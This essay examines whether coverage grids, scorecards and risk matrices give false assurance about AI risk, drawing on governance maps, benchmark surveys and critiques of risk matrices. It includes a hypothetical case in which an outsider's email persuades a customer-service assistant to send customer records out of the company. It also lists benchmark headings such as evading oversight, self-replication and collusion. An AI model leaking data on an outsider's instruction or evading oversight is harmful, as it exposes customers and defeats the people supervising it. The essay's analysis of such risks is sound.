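# Do coverage grids give false assurance about AI risk?

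## What coverage grids are and what a full one could prove

A coverage grid is a table for checking whether anyone is dealing with each risk on a list. Each row is a risk, and each column is something that might address it, which may be a stage in the life of a system, a policy or an organisation. Each cell records whether (or how well) the item in that column addresses the risk in that row. Such tables are common in work on artificial intelligence (AI), where the list of possible harms is long and no single body is responsible for all of it. A table with every cell filled looks reassuring, but people who study risk disagree about whether it should be.

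The rows often come from existing lists of risks. One source is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains (*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The columns are often stages in an AI system's lifecycle, such as design, data collection, deployment and monitoring. The Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a map of this kind for over 1,000 governance documents. A grid can also have a single policy as its only column. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the 24 subdomains with OpenAI's published policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models.

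For example, a company might give its customer-service staff an AI assistant, and a safety team might fill in a nine-cell grid that pairs three of the Repository's domains with three lifecycle stages.

| | Collect and process data | Deploy | Operate and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | Filter strips names from training text | Test of access to customer records, email switched off: no leak | Weekly review of access logs |
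| Malicious actors | Screening of outside text for planted instructions | Test with fraudulent requests: assistant refuses all | Test of new email feature, record access switched off: no leak |
| AI system safety | Extra examples of rare requests | Error rate below the company's limit | Hotline for staff to report errors |

Every cell has an entry, and every entry is true.

### Risk matrices and scorecards

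A risk matrix, like a coverage grid, is a table with a rating in each cell, but its axes are likelihood and severity, and each cell gives the level of risk for one combination of the two. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has between three and eight bands. In one matrix the guide reproduces from a British defence standard, a "remote" accident with "catastrophic" consequences is in class B on a scale from A (worst) to D, and a remote accident with only "critical" consequences is in class C.

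Users of a risk matrix must first list the possible accidents and estimate how likely and how bad each one is. The matrix therefore cannot reveal that a risk is missing from the list, which is a large part of what a coverage grid is for. In practice, a team may use both, rating each risk with a matrix and then copying the rating, along with any errors, into a coverage grid. A table's name does not reliably show which kind it is. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes a "Lifespan Vulnerability Matrix" that sets five developmental factors against six stages of human life, and ties safety tests of AI models to its cells. This matrix has no axis for likelihood or severity and is much closer to a coverage grid.

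A scorecard is a list of criteria for marking an organisation or a model, usually with a total or a grade at the end. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came top with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. Other scorecards use weighted percentages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta's safety policy 25 per cent for its coverage of the risks known from the literature, because the policy deals with cyber, chemical and biological dangers but leaves out several others, such as loss of control. The Institute's summary page is laid out like a coverage grid, with domains down the side and companies across the top, but it is a scorecard because it gives each company an overall grade, which allows a good mark in one domain to make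 up for a bad one in another.

### Three claims that a full grid might support

Someone who presents a full grid could be claiming that somebody considered every listed topic, that every listed risk is acceptable, or that the whole system is acceptable. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and the last is usually the one that a board, a regulator or a member of the public wants to hear.

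An organization can consider a risk without committing to do much about it. The study of OpenAI's policy first placed the risks that the policy singles out for evaluation in the 24 subdomains. Its conclusion, given in the title, is that the policy does not guarantee that OpenAI will mitigate any of them. A tick beside those risks would accurately show that OpenAI had considered them, but it would be poor evidence that OpenAI had done anything more.

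Medical device makers have a longer history of judging whether acceptable parts make an acceptable whole. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, requires them to judge the "overall residual risk", meaning the risk that remains once all safety measures are in place. *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, an article on the website of the British standards body BSI that gives its authors' own views, points out that the manufacturer has already accepted every individual risk by this stage. The standard still requires a separate judgement of the risks together, because several small ones can combine into a large one. Its example is a single safety measure that guards against two independent risks (if it fails, both presumably return). If the overall risk is too high and neither extra measures nor a narrower use of the device will reduce it enough, the manufacturer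 must abandon development, even though each risk was acceptable on its own.

Lazzara, in *ISO 14971 Clause 7*, a post on a forum for practitioners, describes companies that skip this judgement. They check each risk against its own limit and, if all pass, conclude that the overall risk is acceptable. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how common the practice is, but a full grid encourages the same inference.

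The inference holds only if the list is complete and the risks on it do not interact. Even then, the risks add up. Suppose each of 144 cells carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm in a year, which everyone agrees is tolerable. The chance of at least one serious harm that year is then about 13 per cent. The Ministry of Defence similarly warns that its own matrices assess safety issues one at a time, so they do not help with the aggregate risk, and that an analyst can make a risk look smaller by splitting one accident into two.

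The people who compile these lists don't seem to think they are complete. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the Repository's team warned that it might be missing risks that are new, specific to a field, or overlooked because of the researchers' own biases. The taxonomy had 23 subdomains when it first appeared in August 2024 and has 24 now. The columns can also be incomplete. The Repository's map uses six lifecycle stages, from planning to monitoring. It follows a scheme from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, whose current definition (2024) has a seventh stage for retiring a system. A six-stage grid therefore has no column for risks such as customer data left on a decommissioned server.

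Some harms may not fit any cell. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) tried to assign risks to parts of an AI system and to stages of its development. A panel of five researchers did this for the five risks they chose, including toxic output and false statements. But Piorkowski and colleagues set aside effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which may not belong to any part of the system, and they warn readers to treat their method as one part of something larger.

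### What it means for risks to interact

Interaction has an exact meaning, which epidemiologists use when they study two causes of one disease. Take two conditions, A and B, and measure the harm in four situations. Write y00 for the harm when neither condition is present, y10 when only A is, y01 when only B is, and y11 when both are. The interaction is

y11 − y10 − y01 + y00

This is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects. If it is zero, the harm from A and B together is the sum of the harm each does alone.

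*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses smoking and asbestos as an example. In its data, the risk of lung cancer per thousand people is 1.1 for those exposed to neither, 6.7 for asbestos alone, 9.5 for smoking alone and 45.0 for both. Asbestos alone therefore adds 5.6 cases per thousand and smoking alone adds 8.4, so exposure to both would add 14 if the two effects simply added together. It actually adds 43.9, and the difference of 29.9 cases per thousand is the interaction.

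A coverage grid would work fairly well here. Each cause is harmful alone, so both cells would show harm, and the grid would only understate how bad the combination is. The assistant in the small grid above is a harder case. Let A be access to customer records and B the ability to send email outside the company, and let harm be 1 if records leak and 0 otherwise.

| | Email off | Email on |
|---|---|---|
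| Record access off | 0 | 0 |
| Record access on | 0 | 1 |

Nothing leaked in the privacy test, which ran with email off, or in the email test, which ran with record access off. With both on, someone outside the company can email the assistant and persuade it to send the records back. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so it accounts for the entire harm. Every cell in the grid is correct, even though the two conditions fail together.

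An interaction risk is a harm, like this one, that needs conditions from two or more cells and appears in none of them alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves formally that this pattern can occur when AI agents pool their abilities. In the paper's example, one agent has one capability, a second agent has another, and a forbidden result becomes reachable only when both are present. Spera admits that the example is deliberately tiny and that logicians and security researchers have known the phenomenon for decades. Still, it means that a developer who checks AI components one by one and then connects them has no formal guarantee about the combined system. The proof does not show how often such failures happen.

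A technical objection is that whether two causes interact depends on the scale of measurement. VanderWeele and Knol show that the combined risk from smoking and asbestos is more than the sum of the separate effects but less than their product. Measured by ratios, the interaction is 0.78, where 1 would mean none. They also note that if two causes both have an effect, they must interact on some scale, so saying only that an interaction exists is not very informative. For public health they consider the additive scale more relevant because it tracks how many people fall ill, and the same reason applies to safety. The objection does not affect the leaking assistant, because when three of the four outcomes are the same and only the fourth is worse, there is an interaction on every scale that places worse outcomes above better ones.

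### What lies between the cells

The 24 subdomains and six stages give a grid of 144 cells. Those cells form 10,296 pairs (144 × 143 ÷ 2) and 487,344 triples. Adding the OECD's seventh stage would give 168 cells and 14,028 pairs.

Most of these pairs may well be harmless. It is hard to think of a danger that needs both the environmental impact of planning a system and toxic text in its training data. The count therefore measures how many combinations there are to search, and it is a mistake to quote ten thousand pairs as ten thousand hazards. Even as a measure of the search it is rough, since a single cell may hold many separate conditions.

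At ten minutes a pair, a reviewer working forty hours a week would still need about 43 weeks to check every pair, and about 39 years to check every triple. Dividing the work by row or column does not help much. If one team owns each risk and another owns each stage, a risk team can see the pairs within its row and a stage team can see those within its column. No team is responsible for the other 8,280 pairs, four-fifths of the total, which differ in both risk and stage. The leaking assistant is an example, because record access came under privacy at deployment and email came under malicious actors during operation.

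### False assurance and the four positions

False assurance is confidence in safety that is higher than the evidence behind it warrants. It can occur even when the system is safe. A company whose assistant never leaks anything has still had false assurance if its only grounds for confidence were two tests that each left out half of the problem. False assurance can also come from a correct result that someone takes to prove too much. VanderWeele and Knol give a medical example of what they call "false reassurances". Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of blood clots by about the same factor in women with a certain gene variant as in women without it. Carriers start from a risk roughly seven times higher, so the same factor means many more clots among them. Someone who looked only at the ratio could wrongly conclude that the variant does not matter when deciding whether to take the pill.

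There are four positions on whether coverage grids lead people into this kind of mistake. Defenders of grids hold that an empty cell exposes neglect that would otherwise go unnoticed. The Repository's project lead, Peter Slattery, told ITPro that without a shared overview decision-makers might "develop collective blind spots". Critics of the ratings hold that what people write in the cells is itself misleading. In support, they can cite *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which showed that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Others, supported by Spera's proof, hold that the failures we should worry about arise between cells, where even an honest entry cannot record them. A fourth group would keep the grid but add a deliberate search for interactions, much as the medical device standard adds a judgement of the whole after the judgement of each part.

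## The case for grids: an empty cell exposes neglect

More than a thousand laws, standards and policies now deal with AI, and even someone who knew them all would struggle to notice what they all leave out. Each omission can be reasonable on its own. A bill about election deepfakes, for example, has no reason to discuss the water that data centres use. But if every other document leaves the subject out for an equally good reason, nobody deals with it. Defenders of coverage grids argue that a grid exposes such gaps because its maker lists the risks independently of the documents, then searches the documents for each one. A risk that nobody has dealt with appears as a row of blanks.

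### A map of a thousand documents

The Repository's map of governance documents is a joint project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research group behind the Repository, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations and standards that directly address AI. An October 2025 pilot covered over 950 of them, and an April 2026 update covered over 1,000. Most come from the US federal government, and the archive includes proposals as well as laws in force.

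The researchers recorded how well each document covers each of the 24 risk subdomains. "No coverage" means the document does not mention the risk. "Minimal coverage" means it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. "Good coverage" means it clearly describes measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more. The researchers also recorded which of the six lifecycle stages each document addresses: planning and design, data collection and processing, model building, verification, deployment, or operation and monitoring.

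Checking a thousand documents for 24 risks takes 24,000 judgements, so the researchers used a language model. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after giving the same six documents to five models and six human reviewers and comparing the answers. If a risk comes up in only one document in a hundred, a random sample of six will probably contain no example of it, and the comparison cannot show whether the model recognises that risk. The Initiative is still working on a systematic validation and describes its findings as indicative.

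The documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring, and less often with data collection. A few risks, such as weak security and loss of privacy, come up at all six stages. Societal risks and risks specific to the most advanced models get little attention or appear at only a few stages. The MIT AI Risk Repository team calls the emphasis on later stages a "post-hoc framing" of risk and recommends more attention to data collection. The map alone doesn't justify that recommendation, because some risks belong late in the lifecycle. For example, a lawmaker can't do much about fraudulent users while a developer is still gathering training text.

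*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classifications to count how many of 684 federal documents mention each risk. These are the four most and four least mentioned risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
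| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 251 | 41 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Only nine of the 684 federal documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, and only one does so in detail. A specialist in these risks might have guessed that the documents contained little about them, but could not have learned these counts from reading any one document.

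A low count isn't necessarily a fault. Lawmakers may have left out the welfare of AI systems because they think the subject is premature or that there is nothing to protect. To find out which gaps matter, Hung and colleagues compared the counts with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable different parts of the economy are to each risk. The experts agreed that several sectors are highly vulnerable to multi-agent risks, which makes the low count for those risks look much more like neglect.

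### Twenty-one instruments and 29 risks

Covi Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), a forum post, covers far fewer documents and judges them more strictly. Franklin chose 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (an international statement on AI safety) and the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Scoring each one against 29 kinds of risk gives 609 cells. A cell gets 0 if the instrument does not mention the risk, 1 if it only acknowledges it, 2 if it sets out specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if it backs them with audits, penalties or other enforcement. The average score is 0.64.

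Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories, which makes 168 larger cells. Of these, 58 per cent score 0, 30 per cent score 1, 10 per cent score 2 and 2 per cent (three or four cells) score 3. Alignment and control (keeping AI systems doing what people intend) has the highest average, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks have the lowest, at 0.30. Franklin attributes this to rules following what institutions can already do. AI companies already run safety tests, so a rule about them is easy to write, whereas a response to job losses needs labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together.

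The companies' policies do well on some risks and very badly on others. On alignment and control, Anthropic's policy scores 2.3 and the EU AI Act scores 1.3. On security and conflict, they score 2.3 and 0.5. But on economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scores 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scores 0.0. Franklin argues that this creates a false sense of coverage, because people see strong policies on the dangers that get the most public attention and assume the others are handled too.

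The post has no survey or experiment showing that anyone has made this mistake, so its argument is a guess about readers. The guess is plausible, though, and it supports the defenders of grids. Someone who read only the company policies would find them detailed and serious, but a grid with a row for economic risks makes the gap obvious.

Franklin writes that no company policy scores 3 on any individual risk, which would limit every category average to 2, yet Anthropic scores 2.3 in two categories. Either some cells do contain a 3 or the category scores are not simple averages. The inconsistency affects only the best-filled part of the grid. It gives no reason to doubt the scores near zero, because a policy with real provisions on job losses or market concentration would be hard to mistake for one with none.

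### Test questions and the EU code

Grids can also show whether tests cover the right risks. As evidence about a new model, developers often publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns parts of the EU AI Act into specific commitments. It lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as make up facts) for developers to evaluate. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks under these 22 headings.

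The biggest heading by far is the tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as fact, with about 105,000 questions. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions fall under it. Five headings have no questions at all:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automated AI research
- collusion with other AI systems
- harmful miscoordination with other AI systems

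Several more are nearly empty. Autonomy has five questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers have 17. A developer could publish excellent scores on all six benchmarks without having tested whether its model can hide its actions from the people in charge of it.

Some of the fuller headings are also nearly empty, because few of their questions test what the heading names. Processing images, sound and other media has 9,502 questions, more than any other capability. Most of them are plain text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram in words, and can't test whether a model understands a picture. Misalignment with human values has 813 questions, but most are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, so a model could answer them all correctly and still behave badly.

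These entries matter more when someone adds them up. Prandi and colleagues combined the headings into the code's four main risks, which gave harmful manipulation 88.2 per cent coverage. Almost all of that comes from questions about hallucination and social bias. Only 642 questions, about a third of one per cent of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The 88.2 per cent also counts some questions twice, because a question can fall under several headings. Loss of control has 844 questions, or 0.4 per cent, of which 813 are about misalignment and 31 are about other topics.

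The empty headings also need a qualification, because Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks mainly from those that developers cite in public, and they acknowledge that other safety tests exist. Their survey of company documents lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the six benchmarks do not include those tests. The count of 17 therefore understates what those two companies test.

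Tests do exist for some of the empty headings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) presents a grid of 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending email or running code. Six of the benchmarks deal mainly with autonomy and control, including self-replication and resistance to being shut down. Nine deal mainly with multi-agent risks, including collusion. But all nine use restricted tools in a simulated setting, and none tests whether one agent's failure can cause failures in others. The grid also has an empty row, because none of the 40 benchmarks is mainly about robustness.

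Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks, covering three kinds of risk, and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10. They present this as a problem because a company's choice of benchmark could decide how safe its model looks. The low agreement also supports giving each risk its own row. If models that did well on one risk reliably did well on the others, testers could leave cells blank and infer the results, but the agreement here is too low to justify that.

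### Mention, effect and error

Coverage in these grids mainly means that a document mentions a risk, which guarantees very little, as with OpenAI's policy. Hung and colleagues found that no risk gets good coverage in even half of the documents that mention it. Of the 332 documents that mention security vulnerabilities, 259 do so briefly and without specific measures. Even good coverage is no guarantee, because Hung and colleagues measured how much detail a document gives, not whether its measures would work.

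According to a published summary of the MIT AI Risk Repository's April 2026 update, the vast majority of the map's documents are classified as binding law, but only 44 per cent of those are in force; 43 per cent are defunct and 12 per cent are still proposals. A cell can therefore be full because of a bill that never became law.

Other entries are wrong. One of the 24 risks is governance failure, the failure of rules and oversight to keep up with AI. Nearly every document in the archive discusses governance, and the language model tends to count this as discussion of how governance might fail, even though the scoring instructions specifically rule that out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model's interpretation of the category is "not correct enough" to support the finding that it is among the most covered. In the table above, governance failure has the second-highest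 number of mentions and the most documents with good coverage. A reader who took those numbers at face value would conclude that lawmakers had paid a lot of attention to how their own rules could fail.

The Initiative found the same bias elsewhere in the map. The model tends to record coverage whenever a document contains governance language. According to the summary of the April update, it also confuses neighbouring lifecycle stages, such as deployment and monitoring, and assigns documents to too many stages. These mistakes mostly add entries that shouldn't be there.

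People who read a finished grid may not know any of this. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard that sorts 19 benchmarks under the EU code's four main risks and grades 18 models on each. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the users rated their own understanding. But the team designed the dashboard to make its limits visible, and most grids come with less explanation.

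### Risks without a row

The most serious objection to the defenders' case is that a grid can only expose the neglect of something on its list. Franklin found that two growing areas of risk did not fit any of the 29 rows. One is AI agents that act in the world without supervision. The other is crisis coordination, meaning arrangements for countries to respond together if an AI system causes an emergency. (Franklin also includes crisis coordination among eleven listed risks that hardly any instrument addresses, so its place in the grid is unclear.)

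The Repository's taxonomy has a row for multi-agent risks, which is why Hung and colleagues could report that only nine documents mention them. With a slightly older or shorter list, those nine mentions would have fallen under other rows, and the table would have looked fuller. Omitting a row can easily make a grid look more complete, even if no one intends it.

### Why an empty cell carries more information

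Despite these problems, an empty cell is usually strong evidence that nobody has acted on a risk, because it is hard to write a policy against a risk, or a test for it, without mentioning the risk somewhere. A full cell is only weak evidence that somebody has acted, since it is very easy to mention a risk and do nothing about it.

Suppose a company has dealt properly with half of the risks on its list. Its grid has an entry for 95 per cent of those, because the work nearly always leaves some trace in writing. It also has an entry for 60 per cent of the risks the company has not dealt with, because a passing mention is enough to fill a cell. Before looking at the grid, an outsider would give any one risk a 50 per cent chance of having been dealt with. A full cell raises that chance to 61 per cent, and an empty one lowers it to 11 per cent. These figures are invented, but the same pattern appears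 whenever most people who deal with a risk mention it and many others mention it without dealing with it.

Classification errors usually hide empty cells rather than create them. In a check against human experts, the model that sorted the benchmark questions for Prandi and colleagues found 76 per cent of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. If the six benchmarks contained just five questions about evading oversight, and the model had a 24 per cent chance of missing each one independently, the chance of missing all five would be less than one in a thousand. This calculation fails if the model misunderstands the whole category, because it could then miss every example. By contrast, a model that wrongly put just one question in 40,000 under autonomy would produce about five such questions from this collection, which is the number Prandi and colleagues report.

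The governance map gives some evidence that a grid's blanks are more dependable than its filled cells. Between the pilot and the later work, the researchers revised the model's instructions and replaced a five-point scale with the three-point one, and Hung and colleagues then looked only at federal documents. Lack of transparency fell from among the three most covered risks in the pilot to sixth in the federal count, behind robustness, AI races and privacy. The three least covered risks were the same both times: AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort.

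All of this assumes that the grid's columns include everything that might have dealt with the risk. Finance is the clearest case where they may not. The experts rated the sector "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, yet only 20 per cent of the federal documents that cover AI-enabled fraud mention finance. But finance is heavily regulated, and AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that never mention AI. A bank that uses AI to mislead its customers may be breaking a decades-old law. Hung and colleagues therefore treat low coverage as a reason to investigate further rather than conclude that the sector lacks protection.

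In the invented example, leaving out columns like these would lower the share of properly handled risks that have an entry. If that share fell from 95 to 70 per cent, an empty cell would still leave a 43 per cent chance that someone had dealt with the risk, and a full cell would raise the chance only to 54 per cent. The outsider would learn little from either. Someone who finds a blank should therefore check what the grid left out before calling it neglect. This is usually much less work than checking whether every full cell deserves its entry.

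## The case that the ratings inside cells mislead

Many grids have a rating in each cell, such as "good coverage" or a score from 0 to 3, instead of a tick. Critics argue that a rating can leave people worse off than no rating, even though it looks more informative than a tick. Most of their evidence comes from risk matrices, the tables that turn a likelihood and a severity into a level of risk. Engineers and risk managers have used risk matrices for decades, so the faults of these matrices are better known than those of coverage grids.

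In the best-known critique, Cox argued in 2008 that risk matrices have poor resolution, sometimes rank risks in the wrong order, are a bad basis for allocating money, and depend on subjective judgements that can differ between users.

### Coarse and ambiguous categories

A matrix sorts every risk into one of a few categories, so very different risks can get the same rating. Cox calls this "range compression". For example, the UK Ministry of Defence describes a likelihood band from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 a year, and a severity band from one to ten deaths. A risk at the bottom of both bands causes an average of one death every 100,000 years, while a risk at the top of both causes one every 1,000 years. Both are in the same cell, although the second is a hundred times worse.

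The top category can hide even larger differences because it often has no upper limit. According to a guest post on the Wolters Kluwer website, an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization has no separate category for accidents that kill one or two people, so they have to go in the same category as the loss of a whole aircraft with mass casualties. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

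Two people can also give the same risk different ratings. A warehouse fire might destroy a few boxes or kill several workers, and a matrix doesn't specify which outcome to rate. Vague wording makes this worse. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from ISO 26262, a car safety standard. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. Someone rating a situation that comes up six times a year could defend either level. In a borderline case, choosing the lower level could move a product from safety class D to the less demanding class C, which Krisper says would halve the development effort. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to choose the lower level.

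Ratings are also a poor guide to spending. A sensible budget depends on how much each safety measure would reduce a risk and what it would cost, and a rating contains neither. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the true risk is their product. A simple matrix cuts both scales at 0.5 and rates a hazard high if both values are above the cut, medium if one is, and low if neither is. Reducing a hazard from 0.51 on both scales to 0.51 and 0.49 lowers the risk by 4 per cent and changes the rating from high to medium. Reducing another from 0.95 on both scales to 0.95 and 0.55 lowers the risk by 42 per cent, but the rating is still high. A manager judged on the number of high ratings would pay for the first improvement.

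### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

Coarse ratings might still be useful if a medium risk were always larger than a low one. Cox used the same simple matrix to show that this can fail completely. His example assumes that frequency and severity always add up to a fixed number, so that more serious hazards are less frequent. With a total of 0.75, some of the possible hazards are these:

| Frequency | Severity | Risk (frequency × severity) | Rating |
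|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |

The hazard at 0.60 and 0.15 is rated medium and the hazard at 0.30 and 0.45 is rated low, even though the medium hazard has a risk of 0.090 and the low one has a risk of 0.135.

The same thing happens for every hazard on the line. When two numbers have a fixed total, their product is largest when they are equal and shrinks as they move apart. A hazard is rated low only if both values are between 0.25 and 0.5, so its risk is at least 0.125. It is rated medium if one value is above 0.5, which forces the other below 0.25 and the risk below 0.125. No hazard is rated high, because two values above 0.5 would add up to more than 0.75. Every hazard rated medium is therefore a smaller risk than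 every hazard rated low.

If the hazards are spread evenly along the line, two chosen at random have different ratings 44 per cent of the time, and the matrix then always gives the smaller risk the higher rating. Someone who trusted the ratings and tossed a coin when they were equal would pick the larger risk 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who ignored the matrix and always tossed a coin. Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" in cases of this kind.

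The example depends on a negative correlation, meaning that frequency tends to fall as severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this to be common because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents and so make them rare. But a negative correlation doesn't always cause reversals. If frequency and severity added up to 1.25 instead of 0.75, every hazard rated high would be a larger risk than every hazard rated medium, and the matrix would correctly rank any two hazards with different ratings.

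Cox also has a more practical example, which Krisper retells. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small leak would count as negligible in severity and get a medium rating overall, while the large one would get a high rating. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the large one. If the damage depends on the total amount of fuel, the ratings are the wrong way round. (If the main danger is that a large pool of fuel will catch fire, they may be right.)

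### The colours that a consistent matrix must have

Cox then asked what a matrix needs to avoid the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his three conditions, which apply to matrices that use red for the highest risk and green for the lowest.

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
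- Betweenness: if likelihood and severity both rise steadily, a risk cannot go from a green cell to a red one without passing through a cell of another colour.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks should have the same colour. No matrix can achieve this everywhere, so Cox enforces it only for red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the reverse.

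These leave very little choice, although they sound undemanding. Risks of equal size form a curve that slopes downwards across the matrix, because a more severe event must be less likely for the product of severity and likelihood to stay the same. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

As a result, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose a matrix divides each scale into thirds, with a green cell in the middle and a red cell to its right. A risk of 0.65 on both scales is in the green cell and has a product of 0.42. A risk with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.68 is in the red cell, but its product is only 0.24.

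Red cells also can't appear in the bottom row or the left-hand column. Those cells contain events with almost no likelihood or almost no severity, and some of these are smaller risks than some events in the green cell at the bottom left. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

Together, the three conditions mean that the entire bottom row and left-hand column must be green, and that the row and column next to them can't contain red. Only one pattern meets these conditions in a three-by-three matrix with three colours.

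| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one permitted pattern, with seven green cells, five yellow cells and a block of four red cells in the top right corner.

Many safety teams would dislike the bottom right cell, where an unlikely catastrophe gets the same colour as an unlikely nuisance. That result depends on the lowest likelihood band extending to zero. If the band stopped at one in a million, the cell might contain no tiny risks, and a stronger colour could be consistent.

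Even the permitted pattern can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A risk with a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.3 has a product of 0.27 and is rated green, while a risk of 0.4 on both scales has a product of 0.16 and is rated yellow. The conditions guarantee only that every red risk is larger than every green one. If risks were spread evenly over the three-by-three matrix, that guarantee would apply to only about 12 per cent of pairs.

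### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for these problems in matrices that the oil and gas industry recommends. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their review. They searched an industry database and found 527 papers that mention risk matrices, 407 of them from 2000 or later. Of those 407, 68 both promoted matrices as best practice and showed one. Removing repeated examples left 30.

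Most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells contained smaller risks than some yellow ones. The team also discusses range compression, where losses of very different sizes get the same score. In one scheme, every loss above $20 million gets the top score of 6, so a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil spill, scores the same as a loss of just over $20 million.

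The review also describes three flaws that the team had not found in earlier work. One is that when people multiply scores, the ranking can depend on which way the scale runs, though it shouldn't. A higher score means a worse risk in 25 of the papers, and a lower score does in the other five. For example, a likely but minor risk might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and a moderate risk 3 for both. The products are 5 and 9, so the moderate risk ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst score and 5 the best, the minor risk scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and the moderate risk still scores 3 for both. The products are still 5 and 9, but a lower product is now worse, so the minor risk ranks as worse.

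A second flaw is that small changes to the boundaries between categories can change the ranking a great deal. The ranking stayed the same only for consequence categories with ascending scores. A third flaw is that the scores distort the distances between risks. In the scheme above, a loss of $5 million scores 5 and a loss of $50 billion scores 6. The team adapted a measure of distortion called the "lie factor" from the study of graphics, but none of the 30 papers contained enough data to calculate it.

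The review is good evidence that badly designed matrices are common, even among people who recommend using matrices. It does not measure how often a bad matrix led a company to a worse decision. JPT reports that the team found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions, and argues that supporters should have to provide one.

### Replies from people who use matrices

Cox concluded that people should use matrices "with caution", not abandon them, and should explain the judgements built into them. Julian Talbot, who carries out security risk assessments, agrees. In *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023), he accepts most of the criticisms but says that they apply to poor matrices used in isolation. Hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix, for instance. Experienced assessors first study the threats in detail, and they consider more than the rating before deciding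 what to spend.

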